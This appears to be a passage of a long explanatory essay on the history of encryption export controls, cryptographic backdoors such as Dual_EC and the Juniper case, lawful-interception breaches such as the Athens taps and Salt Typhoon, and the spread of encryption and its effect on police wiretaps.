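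Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the 1999 survey during the dispute over phones and messaging apps. They listed all the products they could find, 865 from 55 countries, of which 546 came from outside the United States. Very few products from the 1999 list reappeared. Neither list was a random sample, so the drop from 805 foreign products to 546 does not prove that the foreign industry shrank. The United States had allowed exports of strong encryption for sixteen years by 2016, so the later survey is weak evidence about the old controls. It is better evidence that people who dislike one country's encryption rules can easily get products from another.

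Both surveys counted products rather than users, and being listed did not prove that a product was good. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the foreign products were as good as American ones. Some certainly were. In 1995 Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, began releasing SSLeay, free software that let anyone build a web server with full-strength encryption. A later free program, Fortify, upgraded the export edition of Netscape's browser to 128-bit keys.

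The controls therefore could not keep strong encryption from foreigners who knew they needed it and could tell which products to trust. Some governments could not tell, as the customers of Crypto AG had shown.

### What ordinary users got

Most people first used encryption without choosing to, when they bought something online. Netscape's browser protected the purchase with a protocol called Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), in which the browser sent the site a session key encrypted with the site's public key.

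The public key was usually an RSA key, which contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. Factoring 3,233 into 53 and 61 is quick, but the work grows steeply as the number gets longer. Export browsers used 40-bit session keys and RSA keys of at most 512 bits, both of which were weak.

A browser and a site used the strongest encryption that both supported, so someone with the export edition of a browser got a weak connection even to a site that supported strong encryption. Large banks and some other approved sites could pay for an exception. The export edition was also common inside the United States, where computer makers often installed it. Americans could legally download the stronger edition, but most did not because it took extra effort.

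Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argued in a talk that online commerce could not have grown as it did without the strong encryption that the government freed in 1999. She thought that mass surveillance by companies followed from this. Daniel Bernstein, who had sued the government over his Snuffle program, replied in *The sins of the 90s* (2024), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, that commerce was booming while export controls were still in force. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. In his view, the controls limited the security of online commerce but not its growth. He wrote that 95 percent of SSL connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA.

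If that is right, the controls worked quite well on ordinary users. Bernstein considered this a harm because he believed the controls contributed to attacks. He did not estimate how long the delay lasted.

### Where the 95 percent came from

Bernstein gave no source for his figure. It probably goes back to Shamir's *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWINKLE Device* (1999), which proposed an optical machine to speed up factoring. Shamir wrote in the abstract that 512-bit keys "protect 95% of today's E-commerce on the Internet", but he did not explain who had measured this or how.

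As others repeated the 95 percent figure, they applied it to different things. In August 1999, an international team factored a 512-bit number. *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit number factorization* (1999), a press release from CWI, the Dutch institute that led the work, applied the figure to the keys that protected online commerce. The team's paper, Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues (2000), *Factorization of a 512–Bit RSA Modulus*, applied it to commerce itself, added "at least outside the USA", and cited only Shamir. The Dutch trade paper Computable instead reported that an estimated 95 percent of internet payments used SSL, which is a claim about the protocol, not the key length.

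Counts of web servers produced much lower figures. In *1024-bit RSA keys in danger of compromise*, Murray (2002) reported RSA keys of 512 bits or fewer on 25 percent of the secure servers he surveyed in June 2000 and on 17 percent a year later. Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers, reported in *Most sites ready for SSL progress* that more than 40 percent of secure sites outside the United States offered only weak ciphers in January 2000.

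Murray's counts of servers do not refute Bernstein, who was describing connections. A server with a 1,024-bit key had to create a temporary 512-bit key when an export browser connected, so there could be far more weak connections than weak servers. Murray's counts also date from after the government relaxed the rules. Most encrypted web connections outside the United States were probably weak in the late 1990s, but the 95 percent figure is best read as one expert's unexplained estimate.

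### How the short keys fell

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on PGP, published a recording of an encrypted session with Netscape's export-grade software and challenged others to decrypt it. The next month Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found the 40-bit key in eight days, mostly on about 120 workstations. Netscape valued the computing time at about $10,000, more than a thief would have spent to get one credit card number. But in January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

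The 56-bit keys of DES lasted a little longer. In June 1997, volunteers using thousands of computers linked over the internet found one after about four months of searching. Robert Litt, a Justice Department official, cited this effort as evidence that the police could not break DES in practice, because they had far fewer computers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 to prove that DES was insecure. The machine used more than 1,800 custom chips to test about 90 billion keys a second. In July 1998, it found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying only a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken about four and a half days. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

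Factoring the 512-bit number in 1999 took seven months. The longest stage used about 300 computers and 35.7 years of processing time. CWI put this at less than 2 percent of the computing needed to break a DES key, and thought a large group of volunteers could have cut the seven months to a week. An attacker also gained more from breaking an RSA key than a session key, because a session key opened only one connection and a site might use the same RSA key for every visitor.

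| Date | Target | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit browser session | about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit key | about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56-bit DES key | thousands of volunteers' computers | about 4 months |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES key | one machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| August 1999 | 512-bit RSA key | about 300 computers and a supercomputer | 7 months |

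By 1998 a civil liberties group could break the exported encryption that officials had meant to leave readable to the NSA, and so could any foreign intelligence service with a modest budget. It is less clear that criminals took much advantage of this weakness. Bernstein recalled that in those years it was very easy to find programming errors that let an attacker break into a computer, and many of these errors were easier to exploit than a 512-bit key was to break.

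### Why the government gave way

The administration had faced pressure from several sources for years before it announced in September 1999 that it would drop most of the controls.

Foreign competition was the industry's main complaint. Kehl and colleagues write that by the mid-1990s experts were projecting billions of dollars in lost sales. The trade paper Computerwoche reported that several research organizations moved their encryption work to countries such as Finland, Ireland and India. However, foreign products had been on sale for years before the government relaxed the controls in 1999, so competition alone does not explain the timing.

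Online commerce had grown enormously in the meantime, which gave the industry more customers to speak for and more influence in Washington. But Amazon's growth also shows that shoppers were buying online without waiting for stronger encryption.

Some people credit Bernstein's lawsuit for the change. *On 40-bit encryption* (Reinhold, 2014) quotes an exchange in which Sandy Harris called it the main reason. The timing fits, since the appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein four months before the announcement. The lawsuit also helps explain the looser rules on publishing source code, but the ruling would not have forced the government to allow exports of the finished products that companies wanted to sell.

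Congress could have done that. More than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports, although the House armed services and intelligence committees rewrote it to preserve controls. *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* (1999) describes a more cautious Senate bill, which would have allowed exports of stronger encryption to online merchants, publicly traded companies and the governments of certain countries. By January 2002, it would also have freed products that used the new AES cipher. The Commerce Committee approved it in June 1999. Neither bill went any further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The administration may have acted partly to keep control of the details, but it freed retail products two years before the Senate bill's deadline for AES, so it was doing more than preempting that bill.

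The NSA may also have accepted the end of export controls because it expected to get at encrypted traffic by other means. A British intelligence presentation from 2010, among the documents that became public in 2013, described an "aggressive, multipronged effort" by the NSA over the previous decade to break widely used internet encryption. The presentation is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it, because it did not give the reasons for the 1999 decision. Bernstein also pointed out that the NSA had been spending heavily on ways around encryption long before 2000, including its secret control of Crypto AG.

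Of these explanations, industry pressure through Congress best accounts for the timing. It was the most closely related to the products companies sold, and it grew much stronger in the late 1990s. The NSA's other methods might help explain why the change lasted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption but found little support.

### How long the delay lasted and who paid for it

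A fair estimate of the delay would compare how much traffic had strong encryption in each year of the 1990s with how much would have had it without the controls. Nobody has published reliable yearly figures for actual use, and use without the controls has to be inferred.

In March 2002, Netcraft's *Crypto regulations cast long shadow* made a rough comparison between secure servers in the United States, which never limited encryption at home, and those in other countries. John Leyden reported at the time that under 16 percent of secure servers in North America still used short keys, compared with more than 25 percent in most European countries and more than 40 percent in France. The gap suggests that the controls still affected servers abroad at least two years after they ended. But France's figure also reflects its own laws, which had restricted encryption until shortly before then. The comparison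 may also understate the controls' effect in other countries, because so many Americans had used the export edition.

Other obstacles would have slowed the spread of strong encryption even without export controls. A patent restricted the use of RSA in the United States until 2000. Many companies also saw no reason to encrypt. Bernstein cited reports that connections to Facebook, which then had half a billion users, were still unencrypted in 2010, ten years after American companies became free to export strong encryption.

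Export controls could have delayed strong encryption in the default web browser by about five years, plus the time people took to replace old software. Netscape released its first browser in late 1994, and companies could not export full-strength versions to the general public until January 2000. Netcraft later found that only 0.2 percent of secure sites were limited to weak ciphers. There is no comparable estimate of the delay for telephones or the private networks of foreign governments, which mattered more to the NSA.

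The controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who set out to get it, but they probably gave the NSA some extra years of reading a good deal of other people's traffic. Those people would have included some intelligence targets, because officials and criminals use ordinary software too. How much the agency learned from them remains secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the benefits of the delay outweighed the harm.

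Under the export controls, American companies lost sales and had to maintain two editions of their products. Ordinary users had weaker protection, and most did not know it. In *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries*, Schneier predicted a similar result from modern laws that require built-in access. He expected criminals to switch to foreign products and the people most affected to be "the innocent Internet users who don't know enough" to do so.

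Some of the exposure continued after the rules ended. An eavesdropper who had recorded a site's traffic in the 1990s could wait for factoring to get cheaper. The European research consortium ERCIM's *New Prime Factorisation Record obtained* later put the cost of breaking a 512-bit key within a year at less than 3,000 euros. Many programs also kept their export-grade settings long after anyone had a legal reason to use them, and attackers eventually found ways to switch those settings back on.

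## Whether weakened encryption was turned against its owners

In 2015 researchers forced up-to-date browsers to use the export-grade keys of the 1990s. Opponents of official access often cite this work along with three real intrusions, into a Greek mobile network, the products of the American company Juniper, and US telephone companies. They argue that a weakness built in for one government ends up being used by someone else, as the 1997 report on key recovery warned. Defenders of access reply that all software has flaws, that intruders break into plenty of systems with no official way in, and that these cases show poor maintenance or ordinary break-ins. Their reply fits some cases better than others, depending on what the attackers could have done without the weakness.

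### Export-grade keys in modern browsers

At the start of a secure connection, a browser lists the kinds of encryption it supports and the website picks one. After the export rules ended, many sites kept their export-grade options so that old browsers could still connect. Engineers thought this did little harm, because new browsers no longer listed those options.

In March 2015, researchers from Microsoft and two research institutes, INRIA in France and IMDEA in Spain, announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker must control part of the network between the browser and the site, as the operator of a café's wifi does. *Attack of the week* (2015), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explained the steps. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the weaker export kind. The site replies with a 512-bit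 key, signed with its genuine long-term key. The browser should reject the short key because it never asked for one, but a bug in Apple's software and in OpenSSL, a free library used on Android phones, made it accept. The attacker then factors the short key and can read and alter everything that follows.

Factoring a key took about seven and a half hours, too long to do while a page loaded. But a common type of web server created one export key at startup and kept using it until someone restarted the server. An attacker could therefore factor the key once and use it against every vulnerable visitor until the restart. Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer at the University of Pennsylvania, did the factoring on rented Amazon computers for $104 a key.

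About 36.7 percent of the 14 million sites whose certificates browsers trusted accepted export-grade RSA. Most of these sites used companies such as Akamai to deliver their pages. Among the million most popular sites, the share was just under 10 percent. The FBI's page for reporting tips and the NSA's public website were both vulnerable. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's site by altering the page that a visitor saw. They did not break into the NSA, since Akamai ran the site.

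A second attack, Logjam, worked in much the same way against Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues traced it in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) to a design flaw in TLS, SSL's successor. The site signed the numbers it sent for the exchange, but the signature did not cover the kind of encryption the site had chosen. An attacker could therefore ask the site for an export-grade exchange and tell the browser that the reply was an ordinary one. The browser would find a valid signature on a 512-bit prime and continue the connection.

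Most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it in advance. Adrian and colleagues spent about a week on each of two primes, using 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for part of the work. After that, they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. This was too slow for some browsers, but they could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it harmless warning messages. The two primes covered 92 percent of the vulnerable sites, because most sites used whatever prime came with their software. Logjam affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular secure sites and 3.4 percent of all sites with trusted certificates.

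The defenders' case for blaming poor maintenance is fairly strong for FREAK. The CERT Coordination Center's 2015 warning, *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)*, described software that accepted weak keys it had not requested. Sites had also kept the export options for fifteen years, though nobody required them to. Poor maintenance explains less about Logjam, because a browser that followed the protocol correctly could still be vulnerable. The export rules did not cause the bugs, but both attacks needed a 512-bit mode to switch to, and that mode existed because of the rules.

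People also choose weak keys when no government requires them to. In 2024 the security researcher Andreas Wulf and his team examined the keys organizations use to sign outgoing email. According to SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*, 1,726 of the 476,617 records they found had keys shorter than 1,024 bits. The team broke a 512-bit key in less than four days on a rented server and used it to send a forged message. The server cost about 8 euros, according to heise online's *Emails*.

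Adrian and colleagues found a larger risk, also unrelated to export rules. They estimated that special hardware costing roughly $13 million could complete the advance computation for one 1,024-bit prime each year. Doing this for a single widely shared prime would expose about 66 percent of one common type of virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted links that companies use between offices. Leaked documents describing how the NSA decrypted VPN traffic were consistent with such an attack, though the agency might have used other methods.

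No theft using the FREAK or Logjam attacks is publicly known. The attacks are good evidence that a deliberate weakness can outlast the policy behind it by many years, but weaker evidence that criminals or spies benefited from this one.

### The Athens phone taps

In Athens, by contrast, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people on the Vodafone Greece network, including Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The taps began around the time of the August 2004 Olympics and continued until March 2005.

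Mobile calls were encrypted on the radio link between the phone and the nearest base station, but Vodafone's network carried them in readable form. The intruders attacked the exchanges inside that network. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the method from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the exchanges, included software in them that could copy a call and send the copy to the police. It sold a separate program that let a phone company's staff enter each court-approved tap and keep a record of it. Vodafone had not bought that program, but an upgrade in January 2003 installed the call-copying software, so the network could tap phones but lacked the normal system for managing the taps. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that phone companies had to pay Ericsson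 millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate the feature.

The intruders activated the exchange's wiretapping feature without paying for it. They altered 29 blocks of the exchange's software while it was running. Ericsson allowed such changes so that phone companies could install updates without cutting off calls. The intruders' program, equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code, sent copies of the calls to 14 prepaid phones. It hid the list of tapped numbers in its own memory and kept its activity out of the exchange's records. An administrator could type an ordinary command followed by six spaces to switch off both the log and the alarm that would have reported that the log was off.

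On 24 January 2005, the intruders updated their program and accidentally blocked some text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the program in early March. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal almost at once, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. Vodafone later wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitor records under its usual retention policy. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

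Prevelakis and Spinellis did not know in 2007 who was responsible for the wiretaps. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for an American they identified as a CIA officer. *The Intercept* reported that year that American intelligence had helped Greece with surveillance for the Olympics and kept the taps running afterwards. No court has established that American intelligence was responsible. No one has found recordings of the calls, so it is unclear how much the listeners learned.

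Greek wiretap policy was not the direct cause. The decree that set out procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone ordered the removal of the rogue program. Ericsson had built the wiretapping feature for phone companies around the world whose governments wanted it, and Vodafone Greece received it in a general upgrade.

The usual defence of access has some merit here because Vodafone handled the investigation badly and lacked Ericsson's management program. With that program, auditors could have compared the active taps with the court-approved ones, though the intruders had hidden their list outside the official register. Spinellis noted on his blog that two American security experts drew somewhat different lessons from the case. Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, thought interception features were inviting targets for abuse. Steven Bellovin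 agreed but emphasized logging and procedures more.

Blaze's point seems more important. People skilled enough to rewrite an exchange's software might have found another way to copy calls, but Ericsson had already written and tested the hardest part for them. Better logs might have revealed the taps sooner without making them harder to set up.

### Dual_EC and the Juniper firewalls

A device that encrypts data needs random numbers for its keys. It usually starts with a small secret number, called its internal state, and turns it into a long series of numbers that look random. Someone who can predict the series can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

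The NSA designed a generator of this kind called Dual_EC, and NIST published it as a standard in 2006. The generator combines its state with one public constant, Q, to produce an output and with another, P, to produce its next state. An outsider who sees the output should not be able to calculate the next state, but someone who knows a secret relationship between P and Q can.

The idea also works with the remainders used in Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. In a small example, the prime is 11, Q is 2, P is 8 and the current state is 6. The output is 9, the remainder when 2⁶ (64) is divided by 11. The next state is 3, the remainder when 8⁶ (262,144) is divided by 11. Someone who knows that 8 is 2³ can cube the output, 9, to get 729, which also leaves a remainder of 3. That gives him the next state, from which he can calculate every later output.

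Dual_EC uses points on an elliptic curve instead of these small numbers, so it is infeasible to work out the relationship between P and Q from the constants alone. But whoever chose the constants could have picked the relationship first and kept it secret. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, pointed this out in 2007 without claiming that anyone had done so. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so an attacker who knows the relationship has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

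In September 2013, a *New York Times* article based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden strongly implied that the agency had engineered the Dual_EC standard to be breakable. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of the standard. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied having knowingly built in a back door. The NSA's authorship and the mathematical weakness are well documented. The evidence strongly suggests that the agency also kept the secret number behind the standard's constants, but nobody has published that number or caught the agency using it.

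Juniper's case shows what can happen when someone else gets hold of such a design. The company made NetScreen firewalls, which businesses and the US government used for VPNs. For *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) examined dozens of versions of the firewalls' software. Green and Heninger worked on both this study and Logjam, so the research on these cases comes partly from the same people.

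In October 2008, Juniper released a version that used Dual_EC with a value for Q that it had chosen itself. Juniper later said that this choice, together with a second, older generator that used Dual_EC only for its starting values, protected its customers. Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran. It was supposed to produce 32 bytes, counting upwards as it went, but the code that called Dual_EC had already set the same counter to 32. The device therefore skipped the second generator and used the raw output of Dual_EC.

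The same release lengthened a random value that the device sent unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needed about 26 bytes to recover the generator's state. After another change, the device often generated this value before that connection's secret, so someone who recorded a single connection could decrypt it. Juniper's own engineers apparently made all these changes. Checkoway and colleagues could not tell why the engineers had made them, or whether anyone knew the secret behind Juniper's Q.

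In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced that Q with another. The company distributed the altered software until December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorized code. Anyone who knew the secret behind the new Q could have decrypted customers' VPN traffic during those three years. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the method worked by putting their own Q into a NetScreen device and decrypting its connections.

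Juniper has not said publicly who made the change. Bloomberg News reported in 2021, citing people involved in the company's investigation, that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government was responsible. It also reported that Juniper had adopted Dual_EC because the Pentagon, a major customer, wanted it. PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* quotes a report that telecommunications companies and US military agencies were exposed to years of spying. It is not known how much traffic the intruders read.

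Ordinary mistakes contributed a great deal. The programming was careless, and an accredited laboratory certified the product without noticing that the second generator did nothing. Intruders who could edit the source code could also add a new back door, and by April 2013 someone had added a hidden password that gave full control of a device.

But Dual_EC let the intruders hide the change unusually well. It in effect already contained a backdoor, so they had to replace little more than one constant and the expected result of a self-test. The new output looked just as random as the old one, so neither customers nor Juniper's tests could detect the difference. Checkoway and colleagues argued that a similar attack on software without such a mechanism would usually require much more extensive changes. This is the most convincing of the four cases against built-in access, but no law required Juniper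 to use Dual_EC, and it is unknown whether any official could use the original backdoor.

### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and may have reached the systems that carriers maintain for court-ordered wiretaps under the 1994 wiretap law. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon.

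On 13 November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The last item could be especially useful to a foreign intelligence service, which might learn from it which of its agents the FBI was watching. But the agencies did not say that the hackers had used the wiretap systems to listen to calls. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims.

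Most of what investigators have since published points to ordinary intrusion. White House cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger said that in one case the hackers had taken over an administrator's account with access to more than 100,000 routers. In August 2025, the United States and a dozen allied countries said in a joint advisory that the hackers had had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws, and that investigators had not seen them use previously unknown ones. Carriers could have closed many of these openings by installing updates and protecting their administrators' accounts.

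The defenders' reply is therefore strongest here. A carrier keeps call records to run its network and bill its customers, so the hackers could have stolen them even without the 1994 law. The same is probably true of many of the intercepted calls and texts, which the carriers could access because they were not end-to-end encrypted. The law is a more direct cause of the third loss, since it required the carriers to keep wiretap systems on the networks that the hackers entered. But any wiretap system has to record whom the police are watching.

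The break-in also led American officials to recommend the kind of encryption that the FBI had complained about for a decade. In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials, politicians and other likely targets to communicate only through end-to-end encrypted apps, such as Signal. At a briefing that month, an FBI official was more guarded and recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that a company can still unlock in response to a court order. Such a system might have kept out hackers who had reached only the phone network, as long as the carrier did not hold the keys.

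End-to-end encryption would have protected the content of the intercepted calls and messages but not the call records, which covered far more people, so carriers still needed to secure their own networks. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law required them to do so. The commission withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership, saying that the previous leadership had misread the law and that carriers had already agreed to strengthen their defences.

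## Whether widespread encryption made people safer, and what it cost investigators

Billions of people already used end-to-end encrypted apps when American officials recommended them after Salt Typhoon, and nearly every web page loaded over an encrypted connection. Most of this growth came between 2010 and 2020, at least a decade after the United States gave up its main export controls. It should have protected people from anyone intercepting their communications and made police work somewhat harder, but the evidence on both effects is patchy.

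### How encryption became the default

In 2010 many websites encrypted only the page where a customer logged in or paid. After that, the site identified the customer by a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends with every request. Anyone on the same wifi network could copy the cookie and use it to get into the customer's account. That October, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that listed the people using Facebook, Twitter and other sites on a shared network and let anyone take over their accounts with a double click. Butler wanted to push the companies into encrypting every page. Google had done this for Gmail in January, and Facebook finished in 2013.

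Smaller sites had less money and technical skill. To offer encrypted connections, a site needs a certificate, in which a trusted organization vouches that a public key belongs to that site. The certificate guards against the false directory entries that Diffie and Hellman had warned about. Owners usually had to buy it, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service backed by Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several companies, opened to the public in December 2015. It issued certificates for free and automated the whole process. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends it a random value to post at a particular address on the site. If the value appears there, the requester evidently controls the site, and Let's Encrypt signs the certificate. The early certificates expired after 90 days, so the program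 also had to renew them.

Browser makers track the share of pages loaded over encrypted connections, using data from users who agree to share statistics. In Firefox, that share was about 40 percent at the end of 2015, more than half by early 2017 and 81 percent by February 2020, when Let's Encrypt was serving about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff. Google's figures for Chrome rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, and have changed little since. Google also encouraged sites to encrypt by ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in search results from 2014 and marking unencrypted pages "not secure" from 2018.

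Edward Snowden's disclosures gave the large companies another reason to encrypt data. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. Google hurried to encrypt its links, and Yahoo followed in 2014. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, also credits the disclosures with the spread of encrypted web connections, stronger encryption on iPhones and Android phones, and wider use of her foundation's app, Signal. According to Security Affairs, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, claimed that Snowden had brought the use of encryption forward by seven years. That figure is hard to check, but Gmail's change came three years before the disclosures, so Snowden probably sped up a shift that was already under way.

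Apple's 2014 phone encryption reached most iPhones quickly through a free software update. Android took longer, partly because cheap phones encrypted data slowly, and Google did not require encryption on every new Android phone until 2019. WhatsApp switched to end-to-end encryption in 2016, using a protocol that Signal's developers had published. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, made end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Facebook Messenger in December 2023.

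Knodel and colleagues point out that widespread use of an encrypted app protects people in a way that a specialist app cannot. When ordinary people also use the app, having it on a phone doesn't identify someone as a dissident, as it would if only dissidents used it.

### Attacks that encryption stopped, and attacks it left

Firesheep does not work against a site that encrypts every page, so encryption largely ended that kind of theft on shared networks. It also made bulk collection from internet cables less productive. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2013 that on one day in 2012, the NSA had collected 444,743 email address books from Yahoo and 33,697 from Gmail. Only Gmail encrypted its users' connections by default at the time. Differences between the two services' users may explain part of the gap, but the comparison is one of the few public clues to how much encryption matters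 to an agency tapping cables.

The best evidence on stolen devices comes from American hospitals and health insurers, which must report large losses of unencrypted patient data. In the first years after the rule took effect in 2009, lost and stolen computers and files caused most of the reported losses, but hacking has since overtaken them. Encryption is probably one reason for the change, since a hospital that loses a properly encrypted laptop exposes no patient data and does not have to report the loss. But hospitals also moved records off laptops, and hacking became much more common.

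Knodel and colleagues explain that end-to-end encrypted messages also stay unreadable if hackers break into the messaging company's servers, a government orders the company to hand over data, or an employee tries to read them.

Most criminals did not need to intercept communications. In 2021 a ransomware gang used a leaked password for an old VPN account to break into Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast. The VPN's encryption did not stop the attackers because they logged in as a legitimate user. In 2017 intruders used a known flaw in web software to steal the records of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. They sent the data out over encrypted connections, which Equifax could not inspect because an expired certificate had disabled its inspection equipment. The theft went on for more than two months.

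Fraudsters use encryption too. A fraudster can get a free certificate for a fake bank's website as easily as an honest shop can for its own. The encrypted connection keeps others from intercepting a visitor's password, but the fraudster still receives it. By the end of 2020, more than four in five phishing sites used encrypted connections, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body.

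### A $250 billion estimate

Few people have tried to put a monetary value on the security gain. NIST, which had run the contest that chose AES, commissioned the best-known attempt, *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018). It estimated that the standard had brought the American economy about $250 billion in benefits and had cost NIST $127 million.

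The study compared AES with other encryption, rather than with no encryption. It assumed that without AES, industry would have spent about nine years using several competing ciphers, and would have had more of them to deal with even afterwards. It then surveyed companies and government agencies about what this would have cost them in slower processing, extra testing, more breaches and delayed products. AES ran about six times as fast as triple DES, for example, so a company that had stayed with the older cipher would have needed more computing power.

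Of the 169 organizations and specialists that responded, 74 gave enough figures to estimate their savings directly. Those savings came to about 29 times NIST's costs. Leech and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the savings of the other 95, which raised the total to $8.9 billion. They scaled up the results in seven sectors, based on how many people the respondents employed, to reach $250 billion.

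The last step, extrapolating from the respondents to whole sectors, is the weakest. The 13 respondents from health care and social assistance employed 0.45 percent of that sector's workers. Leech and colleagues estimated these respondents' savings at $555 million and in effect multiplied that by 224 to get $124.4 billion, about half the national total. They thereby assumed that the rest of the sector saved as much per employee as the 13 had. But many respondents came to the survey through security associations, so they probably depended on encryption more than most employers did.

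Leech and colleagues considered their estimate conservative. They left out sectors with fewer than ten respondents and benefits that respondents mentioned but could not quantify, and they assumed that a data centre would have had to support only one extra cipher. Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, doubted that the benefits ran into billions, arguing that cryptographers would have come up with another replacement for triple DES. Most respondents who gave a view thought the market would have been more fragmented than that, and only 19 percent thought industry would have agreed on a single alternative, but they were guessing about events two decades earlier. Private companies in the survey also first adopted AES in 2010 on average, nine years after it became the standard, which suggests that they did not urgently need a stronger cipher.

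The figure for the 74 respondents is the most credible of the three, and it supports the modest claim that a common, well-tested cipher was worth far more than NIST spent on it. The figures are little help in judging official access, because companies would have made most of the same savings if they had all used AES and deposited their keys with a recovery agent. Leech and colleagues also did not try to measure how much encryption hindered police investigations.

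### Wiretaps and locked phones

American courts regularly publish one measure of how encryption hinders investigators. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorized wiretaps that ended in 2025. Police encountered encryption in 525 of them and could not decrypt the messages in 486. Those 486 were 28 percent of the authorized wiretaps, or about 35 percent of the roughly 1,390 that police reported installing. In 2015, police encountered encryption in only 13 of more than 4,000 wiretaps, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016).

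Police could not fully read 533 wiretaps in 2024, more than in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. But they also ran many more wiretaps in 2024, so the share they could not fully read rose in 2025.

A wiretap with some encrypted messages may still produce useful calls, texts and phone numbers, but the annual totals do not show how often this happened. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year, 3 percent more than the comparable figure for 2024, although there were 24 percent fewer wiretaps. But the totals leave out wiretaps that police never requested because they knew the suspect used an encrypted app. Authorized wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, and encryption may be part of the reason. The drug enforcement agency, however, attributed its own steep drop in 2025 to having cleared a backlog of cases the year before.

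The FBI's figures for locked phones were much less reliable. In January 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, said that agents had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year despite having legal authority, and that each one was "tied to a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim, a specific threat". In May, Meyer (2018) reported that the FBI had been citing the number for seven months and that the true figure was between 1,000 and 2,000. The bureau blamed programming errors. *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018) reported that it had drawn on three separate databases and over-counted. ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones* reported an internal estimate of about 1,200, with an audit still to come.

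Even 1,200 locked phones could include some very serious cases. But the FBI overstated the problem several times over while asking for new powers, even though Amy Hess, one of its senior officials, had already admitted in 2015 that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data" (quoted in The Intercept, *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*, 2015).

### Reports of child sexual abuse

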